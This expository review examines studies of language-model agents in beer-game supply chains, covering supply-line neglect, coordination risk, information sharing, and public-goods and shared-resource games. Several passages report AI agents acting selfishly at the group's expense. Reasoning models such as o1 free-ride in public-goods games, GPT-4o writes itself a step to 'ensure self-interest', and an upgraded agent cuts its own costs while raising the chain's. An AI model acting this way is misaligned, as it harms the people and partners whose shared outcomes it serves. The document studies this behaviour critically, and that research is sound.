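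The weights on stock and on outstanding orders should both be negative, because an agent needs to order less when it has more in stock or on order. Under the best policy both are −1, so one more case on the shelf or on the way lowers the order by one case. In Sterman's terms, the weight on stock is −r and the weight on outstanding orders is −r × c. An agent that neglects its supply line therefore has a weight on outstanding orders that is closer to zero than its weight on stock.

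Croson and Donohue introduced this version of the regression. Their players' average coefficients were −0.24 on stock and −0.03 on outstanding orders, so they counted only about 13% of outstanding orders. All 44 players gave outstanding orders less weight than stock.

Jiang and colleagues found neglect of incoming goods in all six teams of both model families, with and without shared data, and every p-value was below 0.001. The same test correctly found no neglect in the fixed rule that subtracts incoming goods (p = 0.99). Both of the learning programs trained for comparison also showed neglect, so the bias is not limited to people or to models trained on human writing.

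But the paper reports p-values, not the weights themselves. The researchers fitted 128 regressions per team, one for each stage in each of 32 games, and used a sign test, which counts how often the weight on outstanding orders was the higher of the two. About 84 out of 128 is enough for a p-value below 0.001. An agent with weights of −0.50 and −0.49 adds as much to that count as one with weights of −0.50 and 0. The results therefore can't show whether DeepSeek-R1 neglected more or less of its supply line than DeepSeek-V3.

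The test is even less informative for the mixed teams, because three of the four agents in each team are ordinary and supply 96 of the 128 regressions. The p-value would still be far below 0.001 if all 96 showed neglect and the reasoning agent never did, so only the teams of four reasoning agents provide evidence about reasoning models.

The agents also may not have known what they had on order. Jiang and colleagues describe the message for each period as the "complete and sole prompt" for that round, and the contents they list do not include the agent's earlier orders. If the deliveries in the message are only goods that have just arrived, and the program kept no record of the conversation, then the agents had no way to know their supply line, and even a perfect reasoner would have seemed to forget it. Sterman's players, by contrast, wrote down every order on a record sheet in front of them.

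### Why neglect alone does not explain the harm

Even if every agent neglected its supply line, a bias shared by every team could not by itself explain why a single upgrade raised costs. The teams of four reasoning agents showed the same bias as the ordinary teams but had lower costs in both families.

In their full claim, Jiang and colleagues argue that stronger reasoning amplifies the agent's reaction to local noise. In Sterman's terms, the upgrade would leave c low and raise r. That could do damage, as the decisive, forgetful agent in the table shows. But if one such agent unsettles a chain, four should unsettle it more, and upgrading all four agents made orders steadier.

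The argument could still hold if reasoning models react strongly only when their neighbours' orders are erratic. They would then react strongly among ordinary agents but less so among other reasoning models. The weight on stock, which measures r, would show whether this happens, and the researchers must have calculated it for every stage of every game. In their conference abstract, they write that this kind of short-sightedness does not fully explain the agents' decisions.

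### What the newest models count

Joo and colleagues ran a similar regression on their four newer models, which could see their own supply lines, and did publish the regression weights. They also included each agent's previous order, so that a habit of ordering smoothly would not be mistaken for careful counting of the goods already on order.

| Who placed the orders | Share of supply line counted | Share of stock gap closed per day |
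|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 69–90% | 13–28% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 47–80% | 14–25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52–84% | 18–25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | at most 27% | 6–8% |
| Sterman's players, average | 34% | 26% |

Three of the four models counted much more of their supply line than people did. Sonnet counted less, and at the retailer and the factory it ordered slightly more when more goods were on their way.

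These results give little support to the idea that better reasoning leaves the bias unchanged. At Joo and colleagues' low effort setting, only Terra and Opus reasoned before most of their replies. Each counted more of the goods already on order than the other model from the same company, although the ranges for Terra and Sol overlap. Two pairs of models that differ in many ways can't prove that reasoning was the cause, but the difference is the opposite of what Jiang and colleagues' explanation requires.

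Sonnet's results also show that neglect of goods on order can stay hidden. In calm weather, Sonnet's orders varied less than customer demand at every stage because it closed less than a tenth of any stock gap per day. The neglect became visible when a typhoon warning gave Sonnet a reason to order more. From the day the authorities announced the port closure until its last day, the Sonnet chain ordered 30.8 units more than in the same closure without a warning. The other three chains had stocked up earlier and ordered less over that period than they would have without a warning. A firm that tested Sonnet only in calm conditions would have seen steady orders and a costly excess of stock.

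Neglecting goods already on order explains only part of the difference between good and poor agents. Opus and Sol counted similar shares of their supply lines, but the Opus chain cost 24% more than the Sol chain in calm conditions.

### Doubt about partners

An agent may also order too much because it doesn't trust its neighbours. Croson, Donohue and colleagues, in *Order Stability in Supply Chains* (2014), call the underlying problem coordination risk. It arises when people's separate decisions jointly determine the outcome and none of them knows for certain what rule the others follow. A player who fears a partner's mistakes has a reason to build up spare stock, even if they know customer demand exactly.

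To isolate this risk, they removed nearly everything else that could go wrong. Customers bought exactly 4 cases every week, and every player's screen showed that number throughout. The chain started in balance with no stock, so if everyone ordered 4, the team's cost would be zero. Each player passed a quiz on these facts before starting.

None of the ten teams stayed close to 4. With two outlier teams excluded, the factories' largest orders averaged 215 cases, and one factory ordered 500. Questionnaires after the game showed that several players had known the right answer but did not expect their teammates to follow it. One retailer had kept 4 cases in reserve, "just in case something happened along the line". Because everyone began with no stock, a player could build such a reserve only by ordering extra, which pushed the supplier into backlog and gave it a reason to worry too.

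Three further experiments changed the conditions. In one, the researchers publicly explained the cheapest rule, which was to order enough to bring stock plus outstanding orders up to 16 (12 for the factory). In another, they did the same and gave each person three automated partners that always followed the rule. In the last, they left out the explanation but started every stage with 12 cases in stock. The table gives the median player's habits.

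| Condition | Share of gap closed (r) | Share of supply line counted (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Known, constant demand | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| Best rule explained | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Best rule explained, automated partners | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Starting stock of 12 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

Explaining the rule cut the median standard deviation of orders from 15.7 to 5.4. Players still counted only a tenth of their supply line, although the rule explicitly told them to include it, but they reacted less strongly. The first group's r of 0.47 is just above the point at which an agent that forgets its outstanding orders and faces a four-period delay cycles endlessly, while the second group's 0.28 is well below it. The comparison is rough because these are medians taken over different people, but it suggests that reacting less strongly steadied orders more than any improvement in counting the supply line did.

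The experiment with automated partners is the cleanest test of mistrust, because people had no reason to doubt what their partners would do. Participants' orders still varied, with a median standard deviation of 1.7. The fairest comparison is with retailers, who also faced constant demand of 4 cases a week. Retailers' median standard deviation was 3.9 in the first experiment and 2.5 among those who had heard the rule explained. The difference between 3.9 and 1.7 is statistically significant, but the difference between 2.5 and 1.7 is not (p = 0.43). Removing all doubt about partners therefore had no clear benefit beyond that of explaining the rule.

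The starting stock of 12 units also reduced swings and costs. Croson and colleagues suggest holding a modest amount of such "coordination stock" to protect against partners' mistakes. Jiang and colleagues also started their games with 12 units, so their agents already had some of this protection.

Coordination risk fits the pattern of upgrades better than neglect of goods on order does. A capable agent has good reason to hedge when its partners are erratic, but that reason largely disappears if all four agents become steadier. Upgrading one agent could therefore raise total cost, while upgrading all four could lower it.

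Applying this to language models is difficult for two reasons. The messages that Jiang and colleagues print contain nothing about who an agent's partners are, so the agent could judge them only by the orders and deliveries it saw over 20 periods. An agent that saw only the current period could hardly judge them at all. The researchers also concede that their framework does not explicitly model an agent's ability to notice its partners' limits and adapt to them. People seem to acquire something like this ability with experience, but the language models had no practice games. Fu and Gonzalez, of Carnegie Mellon University, found in two experiments that people's performance in the beer game improved significantly with repeated practice.

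The game records could distinguish this explanation from cost shifting, in which the upgraded agent saves money by letting its neighbours run short. An agent that hedges against its partners should hold more stock than the ordinary agent it replaced, while one that shifts costs should hold less.

### When a clever agent follows and when it offsets

Economists have studied a more general version of the problem. In the 1980s, John Haltiwanger and Michael Waldman analysed markets that mix sophisticated agents, who correctly anticipate what others will do, with naive ones, who don't. The effect of the sophisticated agents depends on whether it pays to do the opposite of what others do or the same. If naive drivers crowd onto one road, a few sophisticated drivers can largely offset the mistake by taking the other. But if naive users all adopt an inferior piece of software, sophisticated users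 may have to adopt it too in order to exchange files, which makes the mistake larger.

A stage in a supply chain can do either. In this example, the retailer is the decisive, forgetful agent from the first table, and its orders repeat the cycle 12, 16, 12, 4, 0, 4. It orders from a wholesaler, which orders from a distributor, and goods take two periods to reach each of them. Both keep just enough stock to never run short, at the usual holding cost of 0.5 per case per period, and the distributor's supplier always delivers.

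An ordinary wholesaler orders the average of 8 cases every period and uses its stock to absorb the cycle in the retailer's orders. It holds 8 cases on average, which costs 4 per period. The distributor receives a steady order for 8 cases, replaces what it ships, and needs no spare stock.

A sophisticated wholesaler recognises the cycle and orders today what the retailer will want two periods from now. Its deliveries always match its shipments, so its cost falls to zero. But the distributor now receives orders that swing between 0 and 16. It replaces goods only after shipping them, so it holds an average of 12 cases, at a cost of 6 per period. If the distributor becomes sophisticated too, it can anticipate the wholesaler's orders and needs no spare stock either.

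| Wholesaler | Distributor | Wholesaler's cost | Distributor's cost | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Sophisticated | Ordinary | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Sophisticated | Sophisticated | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first upgrade raises the combined cost and the second brings it to zero, which is the pattern Jiang and colleagues report. Neither of the upper two stages forgets an order, mistrusts a partner or lets a customer run short. The sophisticated wholesaler does harm only because the distributor can't predict the swings it passes on, although the wholesaler could.

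Telling the wholesaler to minimise the combined cost would not be enough to prevent this. It also has to know which kind of distributor it has, because it should order a steady 8 if the distributor is ordinary and follow the cycle if the distributor is sophisticated.

The example depends on a perfectly regular cycle and on an ordinary wholesaler that happens to order steadily, and the experiment had neither. It also can't explain why upgrading the factory did harm, since the factory has no stage above it to receive the swings.

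## Whether sharing information removes the problem

In the example of the regular cycle, upgrading the wholesaler did harm because the distributor couldn't predict the wholesaler's orders. The wholesaler could have announced them two periods ahead, since an agent that can predict the retailer's cycle also knows what it will order by then. With that notice, the distributor could have its goods arrive exactly when it needed them, and the combined cost would fall from 6 to zero without a second upgrade.

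Planned orders are only one of the things that stages can share.

- **Customer demand** helps an upstream stage tell lasting demand from a neighbour's restocking.
- **Stock and backlog** at a downstream stage help predict its next order. At an upstream stage, they show whether it will be able to deliver.
- **Forecasts and warnings** arrive before the event, but they can be wrong.
- **Planned orders** remove the guesswork about a neighbour for as long as it keeps to the plan.

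### What customer demand is worth

The simple chain without delays gives a rough idea of how much sharing customer demand can help. Customers again start buying 8 cases instead of 4, but now every stage forecasts from their purchases instead of the orders it receives. A slow stage raises its forecast by 0.8 cases and adds 2.4 cases to the order it passes on. The quick wholesaler, which moves its forecast 50% of the way to the new demand instead of 20%, adds 6 cases.

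| First order | Demand hidden, all slow | Demand hidden, wholesaler quick | Demand shared, all slow | Demand shared, wholesaler quick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retailer | 10.4 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| Wholesaler | 14.2 | 20.0 | 12.8 | 16.4 |
| Distributor | 20.4 | 29.6 | 15.2 | 18.8 |
| Factory | 30.2 | 45.0 | 17.6 | 21.2 |

The quick wholesaler raises the factory's first order by 49% when only the retailer sees demand, and by 20% when everyone sees it. The wholesaler's extra orders still pass up the chain, but the stages above no longer mistake them for growth in sales, so they don't order more on top.

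When demand varies all the time, sharing information reduces the factor by which variance grows over four slow stages from at least 46 to 12.2. The factory's orders then vary as much as those of a single stage with a target multiple of 12, so the earlier formula for G still applies. The bullwhip effect is smaller but remains, because all four stages keep revising their targets.

This benefit is absent when demand is independent and every agent knows its distribution, because there is then nothing to forecast. Stock data can still be useful in that case. In the simple chain, the retailer orders 10.4 cases and its stock rises by 2.4, so a wholesaler that sees the retailer's stock can work out that customers took only 8.

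### Stock levels among people

Croson and Donohue tested this with people in their 2006 study, in which every player knew the distribution of demand. Order variance was significantly lower when players could see stock levels at the other stages (p = 0.028), but the bullwhip effect persisted.

Davis, Flicker and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment at two universities for *A Replication Study of Operations Management Experiments in Management Science*. Jiang and colleagues reproduce their results for comparison with language models.

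| Order variance | Median, stock hidden | Median, stock shared | p-value | Mean, stock hidden | Mean, stock shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas at Dallas | 20.5 | 17.6 | 0.221 | 8,434 | 4,347 |
| Wisconsin–Madison | 30.9 | 19.8 | 0.048 | 1,148 | 4,647 |

The finding was statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold at Madison but not at Dallas. The results differ less than that suggests, since the median fell at both sites and Madison's result only just passed the threshold. More worryingly, the mean at Madison quadrupled when players could see one another's stock. A few people who placed enormous orders dominate the means at both sites. Shared stock data may therefore steady a typical player without preventing occasional panic orders.

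In *Artificial Agents and Operations Management Decision-Making* (2024), Samuel Kirshner repeated the test with GPT-4 in place of people. According to Jiang and colleagues, he found no significant effect of sharing stock levels (p = 0.573).

### Stock and backlog among language models

Jiang and colleagues ran games in which every agent could see stock and backlog at all four stages. Only the retailer could see customer demand, and the shared data left out goods in transit. Median order variance fell in all four uniform teams.

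| Team | Stock and backlog hidden | Stock and backlog shared | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DeepSeek | 18.7 | 11.1 | −41% | < 0.001 |
| Reasoning DeepSeek | 12.3 | 9.5 | −23% | 0.042 |
| Ordinary GPT | 23.1 | 20.7 | −10% | 0.044 |
| Reasoning GPT | 13.9 | 11.9 | −14% | 0.018 |

Three of these p-values are not far below 0.05. After Holm's correction, a standard adjustment for running several tests, only the ordinary DeepSeek result remains significant. In the reasoning GPT team, the larger benefit was that extreme games nearly disappeared. The standard deviation of that team's order variance fell from 46.1 to 9.1, and the mean fell by more than half.

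Order variance also fell in the mixed teams, and the drop was significant in most of them. More importantly, a single reasoning agent upstream of the retailer no longer lowered its own costs while raising those of the whole chain. The evidence for this improvement, like the evidence for the earlier harm, is a chart without printed amounts.

Jiang and colleagues say that seeing the whole chain corrects both self-interest and neglect of the supply line. Their regressions don't support the claim about neglect, because neglect was still significant in the games with sharing, although it may have been weaker. If sharing did remove the harm, it probably worked in some other way.

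### Data and goal changed together

The extra data may have caused none of the improvement. When Jiang and colleagues gave the agents more data, they also replaced the instruction to decide from local information with one to make "globally optimal decisions".

A clean experiment would vary the two separately, which gives four conditions.

| | Told to decide from its own state | Told to make globally optimal decisions |
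|---|---|---|
| **Sees its own stage** | tested | not tested |
| **Sees stock and backlog at every stage** | not tested | tested |

The instruction could plausibly account for the whole improvement. When Long and colleagues reworded one sentence about the goal, some models' costs changed by far more than the savings that Jiang and colleagues attribute to information sharing in the ordinary teams.

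Suppose a single upgrade stopped doing harm once the agents had the global goal, even though each still saw only its own stage. Self-interest would then be the main cause, and firms could fix the problem by telling the agents the global goal. If the harm instead stopped when the agents had all the data but no global goal, the cause would be missing data. Agents may also need both the goal and the data, as the sophisticated wholesaler in the earlier example did.

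Running the two missing conditions for every team would take another 768 games, as many as the original experiment. Testing only the ordinary team and the three teams with an upgrade upstream of the retailer would be enough to answer the question for single upgrades.

### Looking towards the supplier

Wang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs for Supply Chain Management*, came closer to changing only the data. They let each agent see its immediate supplier's stock, backlog and lead time, and told it to use this information to anticipate problems and improve its own orders, without mentioning the good of the whole chain.

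They also gave the agents one of three attitudes. Risk-averse agents had to avoid running out of stock no matter the cost, risk-neutral agents had to balance the two kinds of cost, and risk-seeking agents had to keep stock low and aim for the highest reward. The game lasted 24 periods and used the same random demand as Jiang and colleagues' game. The table shows order variance divided by the variance of customer demand, first without the supplier's data and then with it.

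| Attitude | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse | 6.1, then 4.8 | 74, then 19 | 2,389, then 37 | 54,216, then 378 |
| Risk-neutral | 0.9, then 0.8 | 4.8, then 0.8 | 13.8, then 4.5 | 109, then 6.3 |
| Risk-seeking | 1.5, then 2.4 | 6.1, then 9.3 | 20.4, then 19.9 | 246, then 112 |

The risk-neutral agents' orders became much steadier without any instruction about the whole chain, so sharing information can probably reduce order swings on its own. For risk-seeking agents, order variance rose by more than half at the retailer and the wholesaler, barely changed at the distributor and fell by about half at the factory. Wang and colleagues don't state how many games they ran, and order variance can change more than tenfold between identical games, so the increases could be due to chance. They also don't report costs for these games.

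The reversal is still plausible. Downstream data help an agent predict what its customer will want, but upstream data may show that its supplier is running short, which is a reason to order early or to order extra. Wang and colleagues report one round with risk-averse agents in which this kind of worry spread up the chain. The retailer had 8 units in stock, and its last recorded sale was 2 units. But the wholesaler owed it 36, and the retailer gave that backlog as its reason for ordering 12 more. The wholesaler then ordered 60, the distributor 112 and the factory 256, in a game where customers never buy more than 8 per period.

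### When more data made orders worse

Long and colleagues tested sharing several kinds of data, and some gave less encouraging results. Their games included a fifth agent, called an orchestrator, that passed selected data to the others but placed no orders. When it shared only the current week's customer demand, average cost fell for all four models.

| Model | Cost, demand hidden | Cost, current demand shared | Change |
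|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7,093 | 4,383 | −38% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2,080 | 1,559 | −25% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2,142 | 1,765 | −18% |
| Small Qwen model | 728 | 678 | −7% |

Only the saving for GPT-4o mini, whose costs varied least between runs, is clearly larger than chance would explain. If the other models' costs varied as much as they did in the 25-week games, 30 games per team would be enough to reliably detect only differences of at least about 19% for Qwen and 33% for GPT-5 mini. Still, all four changes were reductions in cost, as theory predicts here. Customer demand rose once and then stayed level, so an upstream agent that saw it could tell at once that its incoming orders were exaggerated.

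The five weeks of demand history and volatility analysis sharply cut GPT-4o mini's cost, but the more advanced models did worse with them than with current demand alone. Long and colleagues suggest that the extra material distracted these models. It may also have misled them. For the first four weeks after demand jumps from 4 to 8, a five-week history contains both levels, so an analysis could describe demand as volatile after it had become constant. A model that relied on that analysis would hold more safety stock than it needed. This explanation is a guess, because the paper gives neither the text of the analysis nor the stronger models' costs with it.

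Data on stock position or the supply line helped little and often made the bullwhip effect worse. This seems to contradict Jiang and colleagues, who found that sharing stock and backlog data reduced order swings. Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflict.

The simplest explanation is that the agents may have seen different information. Long and colleagues don't specify whose stock position and supply line they mean. If each agent saw only its own, the experiment didn't test information sharing.

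The goal also differed. Whenever Jiang and colleagues shared data, they asked the agents to find the best decision for the whole chain. Long and colleagues print no such instruction. This difference is unlikely to be the full explanation, given the results for Wang and colleagues' risk-neutral agents.

The pattern of demand may also affect whether sharing information helps. After a permanent jump in demand, stocks run down at one stage after another, and an agent that sees empty shelves across the chain has a reason to order heavily while its neighbours are doing the same. Random demand produces smaller shortages that don't all require more stock at once.

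The effect of sharing information may also depend on the model, as it did in *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions*. Long and colleagues give no figures for their stock and supply-line tests, so their finding from those tests is weaker evidence than their results for customer demand.

### Sharing with one neighbour

Full sharing needs the consent of every firm in the chain. Jiang and colleagues also tested data sharing between only two adjacent stages in their experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, Qwen and Llama. They tried all three possible pairs, with the same model at every stage. Order variance fell significantly in every case, and they conclude that sharing between two neighbours can bring benefits comparable to full transparency.

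If this is right, a firm needs only one partner willing to share information. But the abstract gives no figures comparing sharing within a single pair with full sharing, and its only table compares the models with one another. The two arrangements could also look alike because the experiment is too noisy to separate them, as 32 games per team is a small sample for estimating order variance.

The simple chain gives some reason to doubt that sharing between one pair of neighbours helps as much as sharing along the whole chain. If one pair forecasts from the same incoming order and the other stages carry on as before, the factory's first order falls from 30.2 to 26.5, whichever pair it is. If all four stages forecast from customer demand, it falls to 17.6, so one pair achieves less than a third of the full benefit. Stock data might work differently from demand data, but equal benefits would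 be surprising enough that the claim needs numerical evidence.

### Letting the agents talk

In all these games a program delivered the data, but agents can also decide for themselves what to tell their neighbours. *Agentic LLMs in the Supply Chain* (Jannelli, Schoepf and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that negotiate. Joo and colleagues describe its result as evidence that negotiation can reduce the bullwhip effect. They also took their instruction to seek the lowest cost for the whole chain from that study, so the negotiating agents had a common goal as well as a chance to talk.

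In MANGO Arena, Amar's four-company game from November 2026, the agents could communicate but had no common goal, because each company was scored on its own cash and stock. Every period, each company could post a public message of up to 200 characters, which all four companies saw in the next period. Depending on the model, 59% to 72% of messages matched a keyword screen for sharing information, and the agents mostly posted their own orders, stock and forecasts. Orders at the top of the chain still varied 13 to 179 times as much as customer demand.

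This doesn't show that the messages were useless, because orders might have swung even more without them. Amar plans a control condition with no message board.

The retailers' results are more telling because retailers in this game already have the best information about demand in the chain. They see what customers buy and get a forecast range for the next period. Their orders still swung widely, largely because they ordered in batches, and messages from other companies could hardly have changed that.

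### A warning that may be wrong

Joo and colleagues' typhoon experiment tests the effect of information about the future. The importer, which is in the distributor's position, receives goods from the factory through a port. On day 11, all four companies learn of a 50% chance that the port will close for three days from day 17. On day 15, an update raises the chance to 70% or lowers it to 30%. These probabilities are correct on average. Because an order takes four days to arrive, only goods the importer orders by day 12 can get through before a closure.

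In a closure, the importer would lose 3 days of supply at 4 units a day, so at a 50% chance its expected loss is 6 units. Joo and colleagues used their fixed-target rule to test how much extra stock was worth ordering. Over 1,000 demand sequences, the best response they tested was for only the importer to order extra, in an amount equal to half the expected loss, initially 3 units. This saved 6.3 per game, about a ninth of the typhoon's expected cost to the chain.

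When all four companies added the full expected loss to their targets, the warning raised costs by 62.8, more than the typhoon's expected cost of 57.7. The retailer and the wholesaler had drawn stock away from the importer just before the port could close.

Language models made a similar mistake. When the update pointed towards a closure, the Terra chain ordered about as much extra stock as a chain in which only the importer added the full expected loss. The Sol, Sonnet and Opus chains ordered 1.8, 2.4 and 3.3 times as much, and their retailers and wholesalers stocked up even though the port didn't supply them directly. No chain gained from the warning on average, even in the games where the port did close. In the Sonnet chain, the wholesaler's extra orders used up the importer's stock, and the importer's backlog tripled when the update correctly pointed to a closure.

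Honest information did not solve the problem, even for agents with a common goal. They couldn't see one another's stock or orders, and each prepared without knowing how much the others were preparing. Joo and colleagues did not test sending the warning to the importer alone or letting the companies share planned orders, either of which might have worked better.

Two other studies they summarise are consistent with this. In *A Behavioral Experiment on Inventory Management with Supply Chain Disruption* (2015), Sarkar and Kumar told human players about a factory stoppage once it had begun, so the news was certain, and order swings and costs fell. In *ShortageSim* (2026), Cui, Jiang and colleagues gave language-model buyers of medicines early alerts about unconfirmed shortages. Stockpiling more than doubled, while total supply hardly changed.

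### What firms may refuse to share

A company that owns all four stages can share any information among them. Between separate firms, Jiang and colleagues name leaks and limited trust as the main obstacles to sharing. A supplier that sees a customer is out of stock could use the customer's urgency to negotiate a higher price. Sales figures could also reach a competitor that buys from the same supplier. In an earlier abstract, Jiang and colleagues recommend limited, strategic disclosure for this reason, but that recommendation rests on the same unpublished comparison between partial and full sharing.

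Firms may also share false figures. A buyer that expects a shortage has a motive to exaggerate its needs, as in the rationing game. In most of these experiments the program supplied the data, so no agent could lie about its stock. Amar's agents wrote their own reports, but the paper doesn't compare those reports with the companies' actual stock.

Given these obstacles, the evidence best supports asking for current customer demand when demand is changing. Sharing it takes only one number per period, and it lowered average cost for every model that Long and colleagues tested. Stock data can help an agent predict a customer's next order, but an agent that sees its supplier's shortages may over-order, which sharing the data is meant to prevent. Training one model on the experience of all four stages avoids sharing data during operation, but someone still has to collect data from every stage to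 train it.

Planned orders may be the easiest information for a firm to share, because its supplier will see the orders in a few weeks anyway. Sharing them would also address the harm in the wholesaler example most directly, but none of these language-model experiments isolates the effect of doing so.

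## Whether the result carries over to other groups of AI agents

Announcing planned orders would help a supply chain because each stage otherwise learns about its neighbour late, and only through orders. Agents that write software or answer questions together may not have this problem. The harm in the ordering chain depends on some mix of five features:

- Each agent sees only its own part of the system.
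- Decisions take effect after a delay.
- Stock and backlog carry over from one period to the next.
- Each agent counts its own costs.
- One agent's output is the next agent's main signal.

Orders can swing even when agents don't have separate costs, as they did for Sterman's players, but separate costs let one agent save money while the chain as a whole loses it. Other groups of agents have only some of these features. In the table, "partly" in the last column means that agents see what the whole group did in earlier rounds.

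| Setting | Local view | Delay | Carried-over stock | Separate costs or payoffs | Output is next signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering chain | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Public-goods game | no | no | no | yes | partly |
| Harvesting a common stock | partly | no | yes | yes | partly |
| Competing for limited capacity | partly | no | no | yes | partly |
| One-pass pipeline | sometimes | no | no | no | yes |

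### Reasoning models in a public-goods game

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) mixed ordinary and reasoning models in groups of four. Each player starts a round with 100 points and either keeps them or puts them in a common pot. The program doubles the pot and splits it equally among the four players. A contribution of 100 points therefore becomes 200, but only 50 go back to the player who made it.

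| Players who keep their points | Each of them ends with | Each contributor ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 200 | 800 |
| 1 | 250 | 150 | 700 |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 600 |
| 3 | 150 | 50 | 500 |
| 4 | 100 | – | 400 |

Much like the upgraded wholesaler, the first player to keep its points gains 50 but lowers the group's total by 100. In single rounds, OpenAI's ordinary model GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials and its reasoning model o1 in 20. Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 players earned 740. These scores seem to count only gains above the starting points, and the most a group could gain was 4,000. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners, but groups with more o1 players earned less in total. GPT-4o also became more like the reasoning models, contributing less as the rounds went on.

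Upgrading one agent thus has the same effect in the public-goods game as in the ordering chain, but upgrading all of them has the opposite effect. Four reasoning models formed the worst-performing group in the game but had the lowest supply chain costs in Jiang and colleagues' experiment. The game involves no forecasting or stock management, so a stronger reasoner cannot make up for its selfishness by doing the job better.

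How much reasoning reduces cooperation also varies by model family. Claude 3.7 Sonnet contributed in 99 trials without extended thinking and 93 with it. DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary model in one of Jiang and colleagues' chains, contributed in only 23, and the reasoning model R1 contributed in none. Because V3 contributed less often than GPT-4o, reasoning could not reduce its cooperation by as much.

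Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o work through a series of written steps before choosing, which isolates the effect of reasoning better than switching models does. With 15 steps, its contribution rate fell from 96% to 33%. But GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one trial the last step was to "consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest", which does more than make the model think for longer. The game's instructions didn't say whose earnings to maximise, so the results partly reflect how models fill in a missing goal. Jiang and colleagues' instruction left a similar gap.

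*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports the same pattern in public-goods games where players can join an institution that punishes free-riders. Ordinary models contributed more, joined the institution more often and earned more than reasoning models.

### When the group shares a stock

A game is more like the ordering chain when stock carries over from one round to the next. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a game of this kind, with a resource that regrows after each harvest, like a forest. Each round, every player takes either a restrained share or twice as much. If everyone takes the restrained share, the stock recovers completely.

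Under their growth rule, if one of four players always takes the double share while the others always hold back, the greedy player collects 15% more over 20 rounds than it would if all four held back. The others each collect 42% less, and the group's total falls by 28%. From round 13 onwards, the stock is below half, so even the greedy player takes less per round than it would if all four held back, a loss that an agent looking only a few rounds ahead would miss.

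Willis and colleagues had three language models write strategies under instructions to be either selfish or public-spirited, then simulated a population of 512 users who tended to copy whichever strategy earned the most. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and total earnings were low. The study varied the agents' attitudes but not their capability, so it supports the view that the objective matters but doesn't show what a more capable agent would do.

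### Herding around limited capacity

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven agents compete for a resource that could serve between one and six of them at a time. The agents ran on very small language models, such as GPT-2. Each round, a model predicted how many agents would try to use the resource, based on how many had tried recently. A program turned the prediction into a probability that the agent would try. If too many tried at once, the resource was overloaded.

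In Johnson's simplest population, identical agents each decide at random whether to try, with a probability equal to capacity divided by the number of agents. The more sophisticated populations add different models, learning from rewards, and a tendency to form groups with similar agents. "Intelligence" in the title refers to these additions, not to reasoning ability.

The results depended on how scarce the resource was. When capacity was below about half the population, coin-flipping agents caused the least overload. Above that level, the most sophisticated populations did best and brought overload close to zero. The populations in between did not rank in order of sophistication. Under scarcity, identical agents that learned from rewards did worst, and adding groups to a population of diverse learners reduced overload.

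The failure under scarcity comes from herding, in which agents react to the same history in the same way and all try at once. If seven agents choose independently, the variance of their total demand is seven times that of one agent. If they all make the same choice, it is 49 times. Groups help because they limit the size of a herd. With two groups of three and one agent on its own, where agents in a group choose alike but independently of the rest, the variance is 3² + 3² + 1² = 19 times that of one agent.

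In an ordering chain, by contrast, agents react to one another in sequence, so the swings multiply. Herding among seven agents can raise the variance of their total demand to at most seven times what it would be if they acted independently. Seven stages that each had the earlier variance gain of 2.6 would multiply the variance by at least 800. Randomness also breaks up a herd but would make an ordering chain worse, because the stages above a retailer amplify random variation in its orders.

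At a capacity of one, the agents that followed their own model's forecast won 84.2% of rounds, but the resource was overloaded in 91.5% of all rounds. Weighted coins would have overloaded it in about 26%. Johnson presents this as individual success alongside collective failure, but an agent also "wins" by staying away when the resource is overloaded. There was room in only 8.5% of rounds, so the agents must have won at least three-quarters of all rounds by staying away. They scored well but rarely used the resource, whereas Jiang and colleagues' upgraded wholesaler did lower its costs.

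In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) tried a similar game with commercial models. Four agents shared a resource with room for two. Groups of larger models overloaded it in 72.5% of rounds and groups of smaller ones in 53.8%, compared with 31.25% if each agent decided by coin flip. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the groups may also have differed in the personalities their prompts assigned and in how the agents' choices were randomised.

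Herding may not be the main cause here either. In one set of games, three agents with optimistic personalities shared a resource that had room for only one of them. The ups and downs in their choices were almost uncorrelated, but they overloaded the resource in 89% of rounds because they asked for it nearly all the time.

Neither study placed one stronger agent among weaker ones. The earlier example of drivers choosing between two roads suggests that adding a stronger agent could help, because an agent that foresees a crowd on one road can take the other.

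### Pipelines that run once

Many teams of AI agents work as a pipeline, in which one agent plans, another does the work and a third checks it. Mistakes can pass from one agent to the next, but no stock builds up and no agent has to correct an earlier surplus.

In *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, Anchan and Sen (2026) model such a task as a series of steps that must all succeed. If each of five steps succeeds 90% of the time, the whole task succeeds 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the time. Raising any one step's success rate to 99% raises the total to 65%. Under these assumptions, a better agent helps at every position, because it improves its own step without changing the success rates of the others.

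That last assumption can fail in real handoffs. In *Two Calls Beat Five Agents*, Prajapati and Mohite (2026) ran a small Qwen model on school mathematics problems, and it solved 75% in a single call. A pipeline of five roles, all using the same model, solved 45% when the roles passed their work along in JSON, a structured data format, and 82% when they used plain text. The model often produced broken JSON, and later roles lost track of the question. Upgrading one agent could do similar damage if the next agent couldn't use the upgraded agent's output.

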